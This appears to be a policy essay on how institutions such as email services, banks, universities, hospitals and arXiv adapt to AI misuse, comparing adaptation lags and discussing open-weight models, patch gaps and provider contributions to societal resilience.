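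GLM-5.3 is a difficult case for Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang because people have already downloaded it. Tracking chips and protecting weights can slow the next model but can't recall this one, and safeguards that users can bypass won't help much either. Restricting future open-weight releases would need China's cooperation, and O'Hanlon notes that computers and biological laboratories are harder to inspect than nuclear sites. Chan suggests that the United States and China agree on common safety guidelines, so that attackers can't just choose the less restricted country's models.

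The best argument for restricting access is that some institutions are slow to prepare defences. A hospital that can't patch its software quickly would gain more from a long delay than a technology company would. But if nobody uses the delay to improve the hospital's defences, it will be just as vulnerable when the delay ends.

Toner's approach fits the short gap better, because it treats a few months as time to prepare. Under Glasswing, major software makers could use the five months to find and repair flaws, but a hospital had to wait for the patch and then install it. Toner thinks defenders with the newest model will beat attackers with an older one only in some cases, though some people hope they always will. The backlog of unpatched flaws supports Toner's view, since a better model doesn't give a hospital more time or staff.

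Kapoor and Narayanan favour resilience, which doesn't depend on the length of the gap. They would pay experts to test and improve the defences of schools, hospitals and small businesses, not just technology companies. This is difficult because it needs money, new laws and cooperation between many agencies. They admit that the US federal government has done little of this so far.

Thompson's stronger intervention could produce results faster, because a president can act alone. But it would not have stopped GLM-5.3 if it covered only American companies. It would be more useful as a short delay on a specific dangerous capability, and Kapoor and Narayanan say that tests before release could give defenders valuable time. They therefore disagree little with Toner in practice, since all three support limited delays and much more preparation.

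AI capabilities for attacking software are already spreading, and defenders need the same tools to find flaws, so most new effort should go into fixing those flaws and installing the fixes. The case for restricting access is stronger in biology, because fewer people need the specialised knowledge and developers can leave some of it out of a model's training data. Governments can restrict this knowledge and screen DNA orders at the same time.

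### The four dates for software repair

| Date | AI-found flaws and automated attacks |
|---|---|
| Capability publicly available | March 2026 at the latest for finding serious flaws; September 2026 for open-weight models that build whole attacks |
| Misuse documented at scale | No public count, but official warnings in November and December 2026 |
| Defence in force | Before the capability, where updates install automatically; varies elsewhere |
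| Fall in harm measured | None |

A phone or browser that already updated itself has a negative adaptation lag, meaning its defence was in place before the threat, although its maker still has to produce the patch. A hospital that installs updates by hand has no single date by which it has adapted, because each new flaw starts the process again. Anthropic's 30-day deadline will apply ten months after its Firefox results, but it sets when Anthropic publishes a flaw and doesn't require hospitals to install the patch.

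To fill in the last row, governments would need to measure how long hospitals, schools and utilities take to install released patches, and how often attackers break in before they do. Counting the patches released does not provide either figure.

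## How fast institutions adapted, and why the speeds differ

Email services had defences against AI-written spam before chatbots existed. Platforms in the United States had no duty to remove sexual deepfakes until almost seven years after the release of the first app that made them from a single photograph. The table below lists one defence from each field and its adaptation lag, counted from the month the public could first use the capability. An empty cell in the last column means nobody has measured a fall in harm.

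| Defence | Capability public | Misuse documented at scale | Defence in force | Lag in months | Fall in harm measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email: filters for bulk spam | November 2022 | June 2025 | Before the capability | Below 0 | December 2024, if user reports count |
| Software: programs that update themselves | March 2026 at the latest | No public count | Before the capability | Below 0 | |
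| Scam liability: UK refund rule | November 2022 | No separate count for AI | October 2024 | 23 | July 2026, though UK Finance disputes it |
| Voice verification: US federal standard | 2023 at the latest | No count | July 2025 | At least 19 | |
| Education: University of Sydney's secure assessments | November 2022 | 2024 | July 2025 | 32 | |
| Intimate images: US removal duty | June 2019 | October 2020 | May 2026 | 83 | |

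Both measured declines include scams that didn't involve AI. Google counted every scam that Gmail users reported, and the UK figure covers all bank-transfer scams.

Choosing other institutions would change the order from fastest to slowest. New York City's schools blocked ChatGPT within two months, though they lifted the block in May 2023. England still has no new rules for A-level coursework after 49 months. HSBC and Chase were still offering voiceprint checks in mid-2026. The EU's ban on nudification tools took 90 months.

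Even a lag below zero can leave users exposed. Firefox updates itself, but its developers publish the code for a fix before the new version reaches users. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each.

### Lags and the open-weight gap

Raschka puts the best open-weight models about three months behind closed ones in general ability, and Barry found them 6 to 7 months behind in hacking (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

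All the new defences in the table took longer than that, and longer than 12 months, the top of the range in the Singapore Consensus. Even if provider safeguards had stopped every AI-assisted scam for 12 months, British customers would still have waited another 11 months for the refund rule.

For some misuse, such as essay writing, there was no such delay. Even a delay of a few months is too short for an institution that needs two years to adapt.

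### How the starting date changes the ranking

The lags depend heavily on the starting date. An institution might reasonably say that it could not act until someone had counted the misuse, while a victim might start from the first harm, even if that harm came long before AI.

| Defence | From the first public AI tool | From January 2023 | From the first count of misuse | From the older problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
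| Spam filters | Below 0 | Below 0 | Below 0 | 42 months |
| UK refund rule | 23 months | 21 months | 82–93 months | Over 192 months |
| US federal voice standard | At least 19 months | 30 months | No count | |
| Sydney's secure assessments | 32 months | 30 months | 7–18 months | |
| US image removal duty | 83 months | 40 months | 67 months | |

The table gives a range where only the year of the first count is clear. For spam, the last column gives the time from the green card advertisements to the first blocklist that mail servers could query. For scams, the period starts with the launch of near-instant transfers.

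The UK refund rule is one of the quickest new defences if measured from ChatGPT's release, but the slowest if measured from when bank-transfer scams were first counted. Measured from January 2023, when cheap tools for generating text, voices and images were becoming common, all the new defences took between 21 and 40 months, and platforms look much less unusual. But that start date leaves out earlier abuse, as Telegram users had already shared fake nudes of more than 100,000 women by 2020.

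Spam filters come first from any starting date that involves AI, because email services had already spent 25 years adapting to spam.

### Five explanations for the differences

An institution might adapt faster if it bears the loss, if one operator can change a default for everyone, if its defence relies on signals that AI can't imitate, if failures become visible quickly, or if blocking an innocent person does little harm. The entries below are judgements based on the six cases.

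| Defence | Bears the loss | One operator can change the default | AI can't imitate the signal | Failures show quickly | Mistakes are cheap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam filters | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Usually |
| Self-updating software | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | Usually |
| UK refund rule | Only after the rule | No | Yes | Often | No |
| Replacing voice checks | Usually | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
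| Secure assessments | Little | Partly | Yes | No | No |
| Image removal | No | Partly | No | Often | For the platform |

Some institutions acted when they stood to bear the loss themselves. One British payment firm overhauled its controls once it became liable for refunds. X acted on researchers' copyright reports, where it risked liability, but not on their reports of non-consensual nudity. The Singapore Consensus similarly argues that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, but that AI developers need stronger incentives to use them.

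Voice verification fits this explanation worst. When a fraudster uses a cloned voice to empty an American customer's account, the transfer is unauthorised and the bank usually bears most of the loss. Yet Chase still verifies customers by voiceprint. The explanation could still be right if such losses are small, but banks don't publish the figures.

Institutions may adapt faster when **one operator** sets the rules. Google can change the rules for everyone who sends bulk mail to Gmail, and X restricted Grok's pictures within about two weeks, whereas many different teachers run the assessments at Sydney. Voice verification again fits this explanation worst, because banks have been slow to drop it even though each can stop accepting voiceprints from all its customers with a single decision. A bank would have to offer them another check, but many already use its app.

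Institutions seem to have adapted faster where their defences rely on signals AI can't imitate. Spam filters and payment checks both use signals that better writing doesn't change. Hash matching, which is used to remove images, is the only defence in the table that AI easily evades, and image removal has the longest lag. Universities fit this pattern worst, since they have run supervised exams for generations, yet Sydney's change took 32 months.

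Institutions tended to adapt faster when they could see their defences fail. A Gmail user can report spam seconds after it arrives, whereas a marker may never learn that a chatbot wrote an answer. Sexual deepfakes are the main exception. Victims and journalists had drawn attention to them since 2017, but the law did not require platforms to remove them until 2026.

Email services can tolerate more mistakes than schools can, which is one explanation for their faster adaptation. Image removal again fits the explanation worst, because deleting a lawful post does a platform almost no harm. That makes it easy for platforms to comply now that the law requires removal, but it gave them little reason to act before.

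Six cases are too few to distinguish between these explanations. Suppose three cases are fast and three are slow. An explanation unrelated to speed that applied to three of the six at random would have a 1 in 20 chance of applying to exactly the three fast ones. With five such explanations, all independent, the chance that at least one would match exactly is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%.

A combination of explanations may fit better than any single one. An institution needs a reason to act, evidence of a problem, and the power to fix it. Platforms had evidence and power but little financial reason to act. Hospitals have strong reasons to install patches but too few staff. Banks have the reason and the power to replace voiceprints, but perhaps not enough evidence of losses. This explanation was fitted to the six cases, so it needs testing on others.

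### The arXiv cap as a further test

arXiv is a website where researchers share papers before journals review them. Volunteer moderators check whether each paper meets its standards. Since 1 October 2026, each person has been able to submit at most two papers a month and have three under consideration at once. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, called the cap a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation. Submissions had almost doubled in two years, from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, and the latest month's papers had generated almost 9,000 support tickets.

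arXiv's cap took effect on the day it was announced, but that was 47 months after ChatGPT's release, longer than Sydney took. Nearly everything in the table above favours a fast response in arXiv's case. Its own volunteers bear the extra work, one organisation sets the rules for everyone, and the surge was easy to see. A cap also doesn't depend on recognising AI text, and an honest author who reaches it can usually wait until the next month.

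arXiv had tried milder measures first. Gault (2026) reported in 404 Media that it had stopped accepting review articles and position papers in computer science in late 2025. In January 2026 it began requiring new authors to get an endorsement from an established one, and in May it announced one-year bans for people who submitted careless AI-written papers. Counting to the 2025 change would give a lag of about three years.

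Submissions rose again in October, to a record 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That was 4.4% more than in September, compared with average growth of about 2.8% a month over the previous two years. One month does not establish a trend, but there is no sign yet that the cap has reduced submissions.

The rule is also easy to get round because it limits only the person who submits a paper. Large collaborations will probably take turns submitting, according to telescoper (2026), a blog about astronomy and academic life. Five co-authors could still submit ten papers a month between them.

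However, total submissions may be the wrong measure of the cap's success. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said that a small share of authors were taking up much of the moderators' time with poor papers, which could delay good ones by days or weeks. If the cap shortened those delays, it helped even while submissions rose. arXiv could show whether it did by publishing how long accepted papers wait.

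Avasthi (2026) objects that the cap limits science to the time volunteers can spare. Researchers who use AI and automated laboratories can now get from a question to a result in days, and even their rejected papers count towards the limit. Because a cap doesn't require anyone to distinguish productive scientists from spammers, it restricts both alike.

Some institutions can't cap the number of submissions they accept. In *Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies*, Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) point out that the effort of writing an appeal or a comment on a proposed law used to keep that number manageable. AI removes most of that effort, but many public agencies are still legally required to process every submission. They could use AI to sort them, but its errors would then affect whose views officials hear.

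### Cultural lag and the pacing problem

The American sociologist William Ogburn introduced the term *cultural lag* in 1922 for the delay between a change in technology and the changes in law, custom and organisation it requires. In one of his examples, machinery had made industrial accidents a serious problem in the United States by about 1870, but laws requiring employers to compensate injured workers became common only after about 1910. Like the UK refund rule, those laws shifted losses from the victim to an organisation better able to prevent them.

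Legal scholars such as Gary Marchant describe a narrower version, the *pacing problem*, in which technology changes faster than legislatures, regulators and courts can respond, and rules written for one generation of a technology may not suit the next. The long wait for the image removal duty fits this description well. But the UK refund rule, which Parliament required, took less time than one university took to change its own assessments.

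Neither idea explains the lags below zero. Both concern a new technology that existing arrangements don't suit, but spam filters and automatic updates already suited the new threat quite well. How long an institution takes to adapt therefore depends partly on how it dealt with earlier problems.

### The case for institutional reform

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) accept that AI will transform society but expect the speed to depend on how quickly people and organisations change. The essay builds on the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, in which Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI with electricity and the internet. The new essay also launches their research organisation, STABL, which will study these questions.

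Kapoor and colleagues call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and want it to become central. They accept that slowing change can buy time, but do not think the goal should be to preserve present arrangements. If clinical trials delay new drugs, for example, they would ask how to make trials faster without making them less safe. They reject two common positions: that institutions hardly matter because superintelligence will overcome every obstacle, and that existing institutions are fixed and AI should be made to fit around them.

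The cases partly support the argument for drastic reform. Universities that simply bring back every old exam lose the benefits of coursework, but they can keep some of those benefits by planning secure assessments across a whole degree. Avasthi similarly criticizes arXiv for limiting submissions to what its old moderation system could handle. But not every institution needs drastic reform, since email services coped with AI-written bulk spam mainly with their existing defenses.

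Slow organisational change also hinders defenders more than attackers. A bank may need many months to replace a voice check, while a fraudster can try a new cloning program without anyone's approval.

### Measuring readiness

Adaptation lag can be calculated only after a defence is in force. Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, try to measure a society's readiness beforehand. They sort the evidence into three groups:

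- **Vulnerability** covers the background conditions that make harm more likely, such as heavy reliance on digital services.
- **Coping capacity** covers the means of responding during and just after an attack, such as emergency services and the speed at which organisations install patches.
- **Adaptive capacity** covers longer-term measures to reduce the risk, such as training security staff and screening DNA orders.

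A trial assessment of Australia applied the framework to cyberattacks and to chemical and biological attacks, using public data. It identified possible improvements, including larger medical stockpiles and better security practice in government, but gave no overall score. Without an agreed standard or comparable results for other countries, the assessment could not show whether Australia was ready enough. It found a useful international index for health emergencies but none detailed enough for cybersecurity.

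A society's readiness could influence when developers release models. Tse and colleagues recommend weighing a model's abilities, likely users and setting of use against society's resilience. A release might then be acceptable in a well-prepared society but not in a poorly prepared one. This is hard to apply to an open-weight model, because publishing its weights makes it available everywhere at once. A developer who judged the risk by Singapore's defences would also be releasing the model in much less prepared countries.

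*Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (Simons, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) adapts the framework to companies that sell AI agents. The researchers ask, for instance, whether customers get tools to spot and stop failures, and they apply their questions to Microsoft's public documents. Such documents can show what a company has promised, but not how well its tools work.

### When small institutions fall behind

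National averages can hide the institutions most at risk. Suppose 90 of a country's 100 hospitals install urgent patches in 14 days and the other ten take 90 days. The average is about 22 days, which describes none of them.

Better defences at large institutions can also push attackers towards small ones. Suppose fraudsters make 1,000 attempts a month, spread evenly over ten banks. If eight banks become too difficult to defraud and all the attempts move to the other two, each of those goes from 100 attempts to 500. Real fraudsters would probably give up some attempts, so the increase would be smaller.

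A software patch also shows attackers where the flaw was, and Lee's results suggest that an open-weight model can now turn this information into an attack cheaply. A large company that installs the patch immediately is safe from that attack, but a hospital that waits 90 days may be in more danger than before the patch came out.

Small institutions also depend more on outside help, which can run short when many of them need it at once. In October 2026, there was a run of serious software flaws that some people called "Black October". *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the specialists who respond to cyberattacks were under strain. Lambert takes this as a sign that the system is working, since more people are now repairing software. But a school with no security staff may still have to wait for help.

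Shared services can close part of this gap. A village shop that uses Gmail gets much the same spam filter as a large customer, and a browser that updates itself protects a school that has no technician. But these services also make institutions more dependent on a few companies, and no shared service does the same for a pump whose manufacturer must approve each update, or for a small college that needs people to supervise its exams.

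### What providers can still contribute

Providers can help downstream institutions even after their own safeguards have stopped working.

Early warning is probably the cheapest way for AI providers to help. They can publish tests of unreleased models and report how people are misusing the models they host. Tse and colleagues suggest using these misuse reports to infer what people may be doing with downloaded models. The Singapore Consensus recommends shared reporting of serious AI-enabled cyberattacks.

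**Access for defenders** lets them find weaknesses before attackers do, as software makers did through Project Glasswing. Open-weight models can help too. A hospital could run one on its own computers without sending patient data to a provider, and would keep access if the provider changed its terms. The hospital would still need someone who knew how to use the model and had time to act on the results.

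**Provenance marks** are labels or hidden signals showing that AI made a piece of content. For abusive images, the Singapore Consensus identifies the main obstacle as getting companies to agree on standards and adopt them. If 60% of the fakes on a platform came from services that marked them reliably, the platform could identify those quickly. An unmarked picture might still be a photograph or a fake made with an open-weight model. A mark also can't show whether the person in the picture consented.

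**Funding** could pay for what the other contributions leave out, such as another technician for a hospital or more invigilators for a college. Everyone benefits when a hospital is harder to attack, so no single company has much reason to pay for it. Simons and colleagues warn that technology companies already use the word "resilience" to promote their charitable projects and oppose regulation, and that this use of the word can shift responsibility onto the people harmed. A compulsory contribution, distributed by a body that providers don't control, would reduce that risk. Small institutions could also plan around it more easily than around a donation that a company might withdraw.
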